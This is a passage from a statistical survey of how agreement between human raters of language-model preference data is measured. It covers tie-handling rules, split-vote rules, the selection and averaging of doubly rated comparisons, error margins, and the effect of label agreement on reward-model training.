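Jha found a similar pattern on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited had both rated 292 items. Neither group was split on 246 of these. The groups' labels differed on 30.5% of the 246 and favored opposite answers on 8.5% (only about 21 items).

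This result adds little to the figures that MT-Bench's own researchers had published. MT-Bench has 3,355 votes spread over 2,400 possible combinations of question, turn and pair of models, so many of the groups must have had only one rater and could not show disagreement. The 30.5% is therefore mostly the rate at which one author and one expert disagree. The original paper had already reported agreement of 65% to 68% between them, with ties counted.

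### Rules for breaking split votes

To use all 10,461 comparisons, an analyst needs a rule for the cases in which two people in a group disagree. Jha tried several:

| Rule for a split group | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B if either person did, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
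| Choose A if either person did, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Choose A if either person did, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

The share of opposite winners thus ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% on the same ratings, and neither figure is a good estimate of how far the two groups differ.

The 2.5% comes from the same 265 or so comparisons as before, divided by 10,461 instead of 2,885, because if every split counts as a tie, the groups can name opposite winners only when neither is split.

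The last rule itself creates many of the reversals. Suppose the two experts split between A and B while both crowdworkers vote B. The rule labels the experts' choice A and the crowdworkers' choice B, so it records opposite winners, although three of the four people preferred B. The mirror-image rules in the third and fourth rows give different results because raters chose B 1.78 times as often as A.

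Jha describes the 9.2% as a floor, because comparisons without a split are easier than the rest. It is a reasonable floor for how often expert and crowd labels would conflict across the whole dataset. The figure is less useful for measuring how much the two groups differ, since some of those conflicts would occur between any two pairs of people.

Jha sorted comparisons into thirds by the difference in quality between the two models. Expert and crowd labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons in the third with the smallest difference and 51.4% in the third with the largest, whereas other studies found that agreement rose when one model was clearly better. The choice of rule may also explain this result. The three thirds average 49.9%, which matches the table's fourth rule (49.8%) and none of the others. Jha calls that rule's effect on the ranking an artifact of the surplus of B votes, and the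 nearly flat disagreement rate could be one too.

### The unchanged ranking of six models

MultiPref's six models had the same ranking under expert and crowd labels, even though the labels differed on individual comparisons. The six MT-Bench models also kept their order. Conflicting labels can cancel out in a ranking, since a model that loses one comparison when the labels change may win another.

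Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the two closest models in the ranking were 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that these two had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples.

Larger rankings would be less stable because more models have to fit into the same range of win rates. If win rates were evenly spaced across the range observed in MultiPref, the chance that at least one model changes rank would be 86% with ten models and over 99.9% with twenty. This extrapolation assumes the shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed, which Jha could check on only six models.

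The shifts in win rate are also the best evidence in these data that experts and crowdworkers differ. The shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. By a rough calculation, with about 3,500 comparisons per model, random variation in the labels would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The two groups therefore probably favor slightly different models, though the difference is much smaller than the conflicts on individual comparisons might suggest.

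### Three AI judges and the two groups

Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. All three matched the crowdworkers' label more often than the experts':

| AI judge | Match with experts | Match with crowdworkers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
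| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) |

These figures cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha had chosen in advance to use all the comparisons for the primary analysis. In that analysis, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reach zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many comparisons also showed no clear difference. The differences all lean toward the crowd, but they are small and come from three models by two developers.

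The cause of this lean is unknown. Jha first suggested that noise in the judges' verdicts was hiding a larger effect, but withdrew the idea because the judges least affected by the order of the answers leaned the least. Another possible cause, which Jha could not test, is that developers train such models on crowdworkers' preferences. The crowdworkers' labels may also be easier to match. If crowdworkers were more consistent than experts, or called fewer ties, an AI judge could match them more often without sharing their tastes.

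### The same person asked twice

All of these studies compare different people, but part of the disagreement they measure may come from individuals changing their own answers. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants kept their original preference in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%.

All 75 original choices in that study favored one of the answers, so a participant who later chose "about the same" counted as having changed sides. Some of the 32% may therefore have become indifferent rather than reversed their preference. But for each participant, the researchers had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the assistant's memories made the most substantial difference, so the answers were not near-duplicates.

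Random errors alone can produce an agreement figure in the high 60s, even between two people with identical preferences. If each person reports those preferences correctly on 80% of comparisons and chooses the wrong option on a random 20%, they would agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Each would also repeat their own earlier choices at the same rate.

Lower agreement between people would leave some room for differences in their preferences. If two people were each consistent with their own earlier choices 68% of the time but agreed with each other on only 64% of comparisons, their underlying preferences would match about 89% of the time. This estimate is uncertain because the retest was so small. If the true consistency were 79%, which is within the margin of error, the same 64% agreement would mean their underlying preferences matched only about 74% of the time.

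The 68% figure is not a general limit either. Within the two groups of InstructGPT labelers, pairs agreed 72.6% and 77.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, the labelers in each group must have been at least that self-consistent on average.

If disagreement comes from random slips, collecting more ratings and taking the majority brings the label closer to what everyone prefers, but if it comes from lasting differences in taste, the majority label overrides people who would make the same minority choice again. To tell the two apart, researchers would need several people to judge the same comparisons and then repeat them under the same conditions. The study of HH comparisons by Dsouza and Kovatchev comes closest. Its students contradicted one another on 19% of direct choices and contradicted themselves on 12% when they switched between choosing and rating. The change of format may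 have caused some of those self-contradictions, but the closeness of the two figures suggests that much of the disagreement between students did not come from lasting differences in taste.

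## How ties change the figure

In many of the mismatches in these studies, one rater preferred an answer and the other saw no real difference. Researchers can count such a case as a disagreement or as half an agreement, or leave it out. This choice can change the published percentage for the same labels by 20 points or more.

### Where ties appear and disappear

The labeling interface determines whether raters can record a tie. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers had to choose one of two answers, so anyone who saw no clear difference had to guess or follow a slight leaning. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes an "indifferent" option as uncommon in human preference datasets, because the label seems to carry no useful information about either answer. Forced choices matter most when the candidates are similar, as many were when Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose among four.

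When ties are allowed, some people use them more readily than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. If the annotators with the lowest and highest rates judged the same comparisons and ties counted as a label, they could agree on at most 74.3% of them, even with identical taste. Annotators who tied more also agreed less with the group's consensus. The paper attributes this to too many ties hiding real differences in quality, though a ranking built from fewer decisive choices would also be noisier.

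A graded scale without a tie option can still let raters express near-indifference, as the middle buttons did in Anthropic's interface. A follow-up question can also reveal slight preferences. For *SAM Audio* (2025), evaluators rated two audio clips side by side and answered a tie-breaker question about which they preferred. Agreement on preferences, measured by Gwet's AC2, was higher than with ratings alone or choices alone. This suggests that raters partly share their slight preferences, so forcing a choice may add information as well as guesses. But this procedure took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a simple choice, and the extra care may explain some of the gain.

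Other ties disappear after people have recorded them. Anthropic left its crowdworkers' weakest preferences out of the HH dataset, OpenAI's summarization team dropped indifferent judgments when it calculated agreement, and the InstructGPT team dropped ties before training. The training formula in InstructGPT has no place for a tie. For each pair of answers, Ouyang and colleagues minimize

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer),

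where σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Without a preferred answer, there is nothing to put first. Dropping ties at this stage does not change a published agreement figure. But if that figure counts ties, it covers some judgments that the reward model never learned from.

### Four rules and one example

Suppose two raters label the same comparisons as A, B or a tie. Four shares, which add up to 1, describe the result: *s* is the share on which both prefer the same answer, *o* the share on which they prefer opposite answers, *t* the share on which both tie, and *m* the share on which exactly one of them ties. Researchers can then calculate agreement in at least four ways:

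- **Ties counted:** *s* + *t*. A tie is a third label, and only identical labels match.
- **Ties excluded:** *s* / (*s* + *o*). Only comparisons on which both raters picked an answer remain.
- **Half credit:** *s* + *t* + *m*/2. Two ties earn full credit, and a tie against a preference earns half.
- **Coin flip:** *s* + *t*/2 + *m*/2. A random choice of A or B replaces every tie, so comparisons with a tie match half the time on average.

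In an invented set of 100 comparisons, two raters both choose A in 27, both choose B in 27, and both call a tie in 10. They choose opposite answers in another 10, and exactly one of them calls a tie in the remaining 26.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties counted | (27 + 27 + 10) / 100 | 64% | 35% | 0.45 |
| Ties excluded | (27 + 27) / 64 | 84% | 50% | 0.69 |
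| Half credit | (27 + 27 + 10 + 13) / 100 | 77% | 53% | 0.51 |
| Coin flip | (27 + 27 + 5 + 13) / 100 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |

The chance levels assume that each rater ties on 23 comparisons and otherwise chooses A and B equally often. With ties counted, two such raters would match by chance on 0.385² + 0.385² + 0.23², or 35%, of comparisons. Under half credit, they would also score half a point whenever exactly one of them tied, which raises the chance level to 53%. The four results still differ after correcting for chance, because excluding ties also removes the comparisons on which the raters saw the least difference.

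Excluding ties usually gives the highest agreement figure, but not when raters agree about which comparisons are ties. If two raters preferred the same answer on 50 comparisons, preferred opposite answers on 20, and both called the other 30 ties, their agreement would be 80% with ties counted and 71% with ties excluded.

Weighted kappa is another way to give partial credit. On a three-point scale with the tie in the middle, linear weights reproduce the half-credit rule. Quadratic weights give 75% credit when only one rater chooses a tie, which would raise kappa in the example from 0.51 to 0.57. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) applies quadratic weights to human judgments of 900 image pairs, with ties allowed, and reports an average kappa of 0.681 between annotators. An unweighted kappa for the same labels could be considerably lower.

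### Half credit in LIMA and Tülu

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, call the half-credit rule "tie-discounted accuracy". Their annotators compared the LIMA model's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts, and either picked the better answer or said that neither was significantly better. On a shared set of 50 randomly chosen comparisons, agreement was 82% between crowdworkers, 81% between crowdworkers and the paper's authors, and 78% between authors. If one pair of raters judged each comparison, these figures have standard errors of about 3 to 6 points, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

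The word "significantly" encourages ties, and this rule makes a tie a safe choice. A rater who calls every comparison a tie gets at least half credit each time, and full credit whenever the other rater also calls a tie. A rater who guesses between A and B gets half credit on average. Because of the half credit for ties, the 82% score could mean that both raters gave the same answer, ties included, on anywhere from 64% to 82% of comparisons. The share would be 64% if all the lost credit came from a tie against a preference, and 82% if it all came from opposite choices.

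In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used LIMA's rule to measure agreement between the people evaluating Tülu, a family of open models. The 18 annotators were researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and students at the University of Washington. They could rate one answer "clearly" or "slightly" better, or choose a tie if both were equally good or bad. With "clearly" and "slightly" merged, agreement was 0.72. Two people judged each comparison in the sample. The paper gives the sample size as 119, but its two parts (63 and 59) add up to 122.

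The Tülu figure is 10 points below the one for LIMA's crowdworkers, and the response options may be part of the reason. With a "slightly better" option, people can record small differences that LIMA's annotators might have called ties. If two raters record slight preferences in opposite directions, they score zero, though they would have scored one if both had called a tie. The samples are also small enough that chance could explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues warn that this level of noise makes human evaluations with few examples unreliable.

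Tülu's 0.72 and LIMA's 82% both need a higher baseline for chance agreement than a choice between two answers with no ties. If two raters each label a proportion *q* of comparisons as ties and otherwise choose A and B equally often, chance agreement under half credit is (1 + *q*²)/2. It rises from 50% with no ties to 56% when a third of the labels are ties. Over the same range, the chance-corrected coefficient falls from 0.44 to 0.37 for Tülu and from 0.64 to 0.60 for LIMA.

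### Few opposite choices on 209 comparisons

When ties are counted, agreement can be low even though people rarely prefer opposite answers. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of answers. One group was made up of highly educated employees who had gone through several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. Both answers to each prompt came from the same model, and the topics included general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. Annotators marked the first answer as better than, the same as, or worse than the second.

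The two groups gave the same label on 70% of comparisons and preferred opposite answers on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie. A reader who didn't know that ties were allowed would assume that the groups preferred opposite answers on 30% of comparisons, nearly seven times the actual rate.

Yan and colleagues also report that, among comparisons marked better or worse, 77% of labels were identical and 6.5% were opposite. These add up to 83.5%, so the subset must still contain ties. This fits the full results only if the researchers removed one group's ties and kept the other's. With both groups' ties removed, agreement would be 77 / 83.5, or about 92%.

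Agreement is about 83% under the half-credit rule and 74% when coin flips break the ties. If both groups chose the two answers equally often, kappa would be about 0.55 with ties counted and 0.84 with ties excluded. But the 92% figure, which excludes ties, covers only about 120 of the 209 comparisons, and some of the topics have answers that people can check.

### Ties that researchers create

With AI judges, the researchers often decide what counts as a tie. Zheng and colleagues showed each AI judge the two answers in both orders and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie. On a sample of about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 matched the visitor's vote 64% of the time and Claude 53% with ties counted. With ties excluded, the figures were 87% and 84%. The gap narrowed from 11 points to 3 because the two models differed mainly in how often they gave the same decisive verdict in both orders.

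The reverse problem arises when a judge hardly ever ties. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an AI judge gives each version a numerical score. People preferred the higher-scoring version in 72.4% of the 2,990 judgments in which they picked a winner. They had no preference in the other 30% of the 4,270 judgments, and a judge that never ties cannot match those. With ties counted, its agreement would be 72.4% of 70%, or about 51%, and the published figure is 51.2%. Treating scores within 2 points of each other as ties raised agreement only to 52.6%, and a 5-point margin lowered it to 50.9%, so close scores were evidently a poor guide to where people saw no difference.

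### The case for each rule

Excluding ties isolates the direction of preference, which is all that a standard reward model learns from a comparison. It also keeps differences in how readily people call a tie from looking like differences in taste. But the remaining comparisons are easier than the original set. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs, but 21.1% among pairs in which the better model won at most 60% of decisive votes. The correlation between the tie rate and the size of the winner's lead was −0.575. Lee measured the difficulty of pairs of models, not of single comparisons, but the same pattern probably holds among comparisons within a pair.

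Counting ties keeps those hard comparisons and allows for cases where "these are equally good" is the correct judgment. *Ties Matter* (2023) argues for this in research on automatic quality metrics. In its example, one metric ranks 1 of 15 pairs wrongly and another ranks 6 wrongly, yet common versions of the statistic Kendall's tau score the better metric about the same as the other or lower, because they give no credit for correctly predicting a tie. The same reason for counting ties applies when a project is testing whether people can tell two models apart.

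The drawback is that when one rater calls A slightly better and another calls the answers equal, this counts as much as if they had picked opposite answers. In the study of 209 comparisons, 25.5 of the 30 points of disagreement were of this milder kind. The ties-counted rule is therefore a poor way to estimate how many training labels would flip if someone else had done the labeling.

Half credit reflects that a tie lies between the two preferences. It suits evaluations in which a tie has a clear meaning and raters seldom choose it. But agreement can rise when raters choose ties more often, so the figure is hard to interpret without the tie rate. Neither LIMA nor the Tülu study reports that rate for its doubly rated sample.

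The coin-flip rule gives two raters who both call a tie only half a point, although they agreed completely. But it estimates how often the same people would have agreed without a tie option, if they had guessed whenever they saw no difference. That makes it the fairest way to compare a study that allowed ties with one that forced a choice. If people share slight leanings, as the audio ratings suggest, the estimate will be somewhat low. A random choice is also safer than a fixed rule such as always choosing A, since Jha found that the rate of opposite winners on MultiPref ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for split votes.

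### Which figures can be converted

The four shares add up to 1, so any three independent numbers about them are enough to calculate agreement under every rule, and ordinary counts can provide these numbers. For *DiRAFT* (2026), a study of synthetic financial transcripts, two annotators judged 100 pairs. The paper reports how many votes went to each option, how often the labels were identical and how many pairs received directly opposing votes. A reader can use these counts to work out how often both annotators called a tie and how often only one did.

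A few of the preference studies also provide enough information, and others allow at least a range. In this table, "about" marks a calculated figure:

| Raters | Ties counted | Ties excluded | Half credit | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and external annotators, 209 comparisons | 70% | about 92% | about 83% | about 74% |
| Two MT-Bench experts, first turn | 63% | 81% | about 75% | about 71% |
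| Two MT-Bench experts, second turn | 67% | 82% | about 77% | about 71% |
| Two students relabeling HH comparisons | 59% | about 72% | about 70% | about 66% |
| Two BrowserArena annotators | 57.6% | 83% | about 73% to 79% | at most about 73% |
| Two LIMA crowdworkers | about 64% to 82% | unknown | 82% | at most 82% |
| Two Tülu annotators | about 44% to 72% | unknown | 72% | at most 72% |

The MT-Bench conversion uses the first-turn vote counts for its two setups, 721 with ties and 479 without. It assumes that these are counts of vote pairs and that every pair has equal weight. Under these assumptions, two raters made opposite choices on about 13% of comparisons, and one called a tie while the other chose an answer on about 24%. These shares are close to those in the invented example. If coin flips replace the ties, the experts' 81% agreement becomes about 71%, close to the 69% that Safe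 RLHF's labelers reached on helpfulness when they had to rank one answer above the other.

OpenAI's summarization figures exclude ties, so converting them to the coin-flip rule would require knowing what share of comparisons the researchers dropped. If *d* is the share they kept, agreement under that rule is 1/2 + *d* × (published agreement − 1/2). The 72% agreement between two labelers would become 70% if the researchers had dropped a tenth of the comparisons and 65% if they had dropped three tenths. At 65%, most of the apparent lead over AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, who had no tie option, would disappear.

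The InstructGPT paper reports neither its rule for ties nor how often they occurred. If its 72.6% agreement figure excludes ties, it uses the same rule as the summarization figures. If the figure includes ties, the labelers could have agreed on the better response, when neither chose a tie, much more often than the figure suggests, as the two groups in the 209-comparison study did.

Anthropic's 63% comes from data that excluded the crowdworkers' weakest preferences, so converting the figure requires knowing what share of comparisons was removed. The conversion also depends on whether the researchers who relabeled the sample could decline to choose. If they could, and their ties counted as mismatches, the 63% would be calculated in a similar way to the 77% in the 209-comparison study, which excludes only one side's ties. Excluding both sides' ties raises that study's figure by 15 points.

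## How the choice of doubly rated items changes the figure

An agreement figure depends on which comparisons more than one person judged and on how the researchers averaged the results, even when the raters and the rule for ties stay the same.

### Which comparisons people share

Suppose two labelers agree on 85% of easy comparisons and 65% of hard ones. If a fifth of the comparisons they both rate are hard, their overall agreement is 81%. If half are hard it is 75%, and if four fifths are hard it is 69%. This 12-point spread comes only from the mix of comparisons, and it is at least as large as many of the differences between published figures.

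A random sample keeps the dataset's own mix, apart from sampling error. If half of the dataset is hard, the expected figure is 75%.

A calibration pool, which a project uses to train or check its labelers, may have a different mix of comparisons. Suppose the pool includes only comparisons on which two trusted labelers agreed. If pairs of people agree 75% of the time on a choice between two answers, three people are unanimous on 62.5% of comparisons. A new labeler who is no better than the two who set the pool's answers would therefore match those answers 62.5 / 75, or 83%, of the time.

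Sending only disputed comparisons to more raters has the opposite effect. In the example, the first two raters disagree on 15% of easy comparisons and 35% of hard ones, so 70% of the disputed comparisons are hard. Two new raters would agree on about 71% of these disputed comparisons.

*SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and possible responses, shows a larger drop. People judged whether responses were acceptable, and the ambiguous ones went through further rounds of labeling. Over these rounds, the share of responses on which everyone agreed fell from 67.93% to 45.79%, and Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28. If three people judged each response, pairwise agreement fell from about 79% to 64%. These labels are for single responses, but selecting ambiguous items would also lower agreement on preference comparisons.

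Anthropic's 63% for the HH data also depends on what was in the sample. Bai and colleagues took the 320 comparisons from the test portion of a collection with about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A random sample would be about 69% helpfulness, but they do not give the actual split. The collection excludes 22,000 later comparisons of answers from RLHF models. If better answers are harder to tell apart, agreement on these later comparisons could be lower.

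### How researchers average the results

In this invented example, three labelers share 100 comparisons, and two of them judge each one:

| Pair of labelers | Shared comparisons | Same choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| P and R | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Q and R | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Agreement is 75% when averaged over comparisons and 63% when averaged over the three pairs of labelers. A third method weights each labeler's rate of agreement with colleagues (78% for P, 77% for Q and 55% for R) by the share of the full dataset they labeled. If R labeled half and P and Q a quarter each, the result is 66%.

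The first average describes the shared comparisons, and the second describes a typical pair of raters. Weighting raters by how many labels they produced, as Stiennon and colleagues did for their training data, comes closest to describing the labels in the dataset. The choice of average matters most when a few people produce most of the labels but account for only a small part of the doubly rated items.

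Unequal numbers of raters cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show two comparisons from OpenAI's released summarization data with 22 votes each, one unanimous and the other split 11–11. Twenty-two raters form 231 pairs, so an analyst who pools all pairs gives each of these comparisons as much weight as 231 comparisons with two raters each. If the two raters agree on 72% of those 231 comparisons, adding the 11–11 comparison would barely change the average over comparisons but would lower the pooled figure to 60%.

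The same would happen in HelpSteer2 if an analyst pooled every pair of raters. Wang and colleagues had five people rate roughly the most disputed fifth of the answers and three people rate the rest, so the disputed answers would supply about 46% of the pairs, more than twice their share of the answers. The published coefficients avoid this problem after the first stage because they use only three ratings per answer.

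The share of comparisons with any disagreement is even more sensitive to the number of raters. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, any two raters agree on 68% of comparisons, but at least one rater dissents on 48% of comparisons with three raters and 59% with four. *Diverging Preferences* found conflicting preferences on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out conflicts in which nobody had more than a slight preference. MultiPref had four raters for every comparison, while most HelpSteer2 items had three, so the number of raters may explain part of the gap.

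### One person's label or a modal label

The summarization project has two figures of 72%, one for agreement between labelers and one for agreement between single labelers and researchers. Only the second rose to 77% when the modal label of three labelers replaced the single labeler's. Gooding and Mansoor confuse the two, presenting the 77% as an improvement on agreement between labelers.

The gain is smaller than it would be if each labeler had an independent 72% chance of matching the researcher on every comparison. The majority of three would then match 81% of the time. One reason for the shortfall is that the researchers were also inconsistent, agreeing with each other only 73% of the time.

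The model of independent errors used earlier for Anthropic's crowdworkers accounts for most of the shortfall. It implies that a researcher picks the right answer about 84% of the time and a labeler about 82%. The majority of three labelers is then right 92% of the time and agrees with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. Adding labelers could not raise that agreement above 84%, because the researcher would still make errors. The fit may be partly luck, since the 73% comes from a narrower set of comparisons.

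A modal label is still useful if the project trains on modal labels. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that a dataset of combined ratings needs a reliability figure for the combined ratings, not just for single ones. They collected two new sets of similarity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, for a set of 353 word pairs, with 13 people rating each pair in each set. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two sets and 0.940 between the averages of 13 ratings.

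For averages, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts this kind of rise. If single ratings have reliability *R*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

*kR* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*R*].

The Spearman-Brown formula applies to the intraclass correlation, which is closely related to quadratically weighted kappa. HelpSteer2's initial helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.465, so the average of three such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.72, even if no outliers were discarded.

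Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, because the gain depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. Suppose two people agree on 72% of comparisons. If all comparisons are equally hard, the majorities of two separate panels of three would agree on 86%. If 44% of comparisons are obvious to everyone and people choose at random on the rest, the majorities would agree on 72%, the same as two individuals. A project can measure the agreement between panels by having a second panel label the same comparisons. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting reliability for both single and combined labels.

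### Margins of error on one scale

Putting the early figures on one scale means converting between the single standard errors of Stiennon and colleagues and the 95% intervals of Ouyang and colleagues. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, the standard error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*],

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. For Anthropic's 63% on 320 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 320), or 2.7 points, and the interval is ± 5.3 points. The table puts the main early figures on the same scale:

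| Pair of raters | Agreement | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, labeler and researcher, small supervised model | 77% | 2 points | 73% to 81% |
| Summarization, two researchers, small supervised model | 73% | 4 points | 65% to 81% |
| Summarization, labeler and researcher, training data | 73% | 3 points | 67% to 79% |
| InstructGPT, two training labelers | 72.6% | 0.8 points | 71.1% to 74.1% |
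| InstructGPT, two held-out labelers | 77.3% | 0.7 points | 76.0% to 78.6% |
| HH, crowdworker and researcher | 63% | 2.7 points | 58% to 68% |

Labeler-researcher agreement was 10 points higher in the summarization training data than in the HH sample. The two figures are independent, with standard errors of 3 and 2.7 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 2.7²), or about 4 points. This gives an interval of roughly 2 to 18 points. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

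These intervals account only for random variation in which comparisons were sampled. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, and the intervals do not correct for that.

### Why 36 comparisons from a ranking count for fewer

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but they are not independent, because they share a prompt and the same nine answers.

A standard way to allow for such grouping is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains with the example of students who share a seminar. If each group has *m* observations with a correlation of ρ between them, the design effect is

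1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, rankings give:

| Answers ranked | Comparisons | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons | Margin of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 21 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
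| 9 | 36 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

At this correlation, no ranking can be worth more than ten independent comparisons, however many answers it contains.

Ouyang and colleagues publish no value of ρ for their rankings. Comparisons within a ranking are unavoidably correlated, since anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Even if two people ranked *n* answers at random, the design effect on their agreement would be (2*n* + 5)/9, or about 2.6 for nine answers, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.04. ρ would be higher still if people agreed unusually often or rarely on some prompts.

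This affects how confidently the 4.7-point gap between InstructGPT's unscreened and screened labelers can be distinguished from chance. If the published margins ignore the grouping and every ranking had nine answers, a ρ of 0.1 would widen them from ± 1.5 and ± 1.3 points to about ± 3.2 and ± 2.8. The gap would still be 2.2 standard errors, but at a ρ of 0.2 it would be 1.6, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

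The averaging rule can also change the agreement figure. Counting every comparison equally gives a ranking of nine answers six times the weight of a ranking of four. Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons when they trained the reward model, so that long rankings did not dominate. They do not say whether they made a similar adjustment when they calculated agreement.

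Grouping can also affect datasets without rankings. If the HH sample of 320 came from 80 whole conversations with four comparisons each and ρ was 0.1, the 95% margin would grow from ± 5.3 to ± 6.0 points. If it came from 20 crowdworkers with 16 comparisons each, and ρ was also 0.1 within each person's work, the margin would be ± 8.4. The size of the correction has to be estimated from the data because it varies between datasets. For AI benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but increased it by only 10% on another.

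### Training on high, low and mixed agreement

A project can raise its agreement figure by keeping only comparisons on which people agree, but the result may be a worse training set. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with the comparisons in OpenAI's summarization data that more than one person had labeled. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each:

- a high-agreement set, which also favored comparisons with many labels
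- a low-agreement set, which favored comparisons with many labels too
- a mixed set, chosen to reflect the range of agreement in the original data
- a random set.

They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on the mixed set learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The one trained on the low-agreement set learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate.

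Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries on four qualities. Consistency here means that the summary is factually faithful to the article. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 would mean that the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order:

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
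|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement set gave the best correlation with consistency, and the mixed set gave the best correlations with coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is much better than the other, and that a model trained only on such cases may learn superficial signs of quality.

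Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarization model and scored its summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The mixed set gave the highest scores before the models began to overfit, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest. With the high-agreement set, two of the three ROUGE scores did not improve during training.

The poor result for low agreement is the most convincing, because it appears in nearly every test. It is also unsurprising, since an 11–11 split among 22 people leaves no majority label. Gooding and Mansoor do not explain which summary they treated as preferred in that case. If they used one person's vote, the model was trained on labels that were close to random.

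The advantage of mixed over high agreement is less certain. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had much the same spread of agreement as the mixed one, because relatively few comparisons had repeated labels. Yet the correlations with consistency for those two sets were 0.69 and 0.35. Something other than the spread of agreement must have caused that gap, and it could also account for some of the differences between the mixed and high-agreement sets. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the random starting values affected their reward models, so they trained 3 to 10 versions and picked the best. Gooding and Mansoor report no repeated runs or margins of error.

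The study also covers only summarization, and ROUGE is a weak measure of which summaries people prefer. The results give some reason to doubt that the dataset with the highest agreement is the best to train on, but they do not establish what mix would be best.

### What a comparable figure requires

Many of these calculations would need no assumptions if projects published each rater's label instead of a single percentage or one combined label per comparison. *Diverging Preferences* released these individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with the support of the datasets' creators, including labels for HelpSteer2 items that the original release had dropped because of high disagreement.

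Taking each HelpSteer2 rater's preference from the difference between their helpfulness scores for the two answers gives a weighted kappa of 0.389. The figure for MultiPref is 0.268. HelpSteer2's published figure of 0.791 is much higher, but it measures agreement on scores for single answers after filtering. Anyone outside the project would need each rater's separate labels to calculate both figures.

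For other people to compare its agreement figure with another project's, a report needs to give:

- how many comparisons more than one person judged, how the researchers chose them, and which models wrote the answers
- who the raters were, how many judged each comparison, and whether they could discuss it first
- what counted as the same label, and how many ties and skipped comparisons there were
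- which labels, raters or comparisons the researchers removed before the calculation
- whether each side of the comparison was one person's label or a modal label
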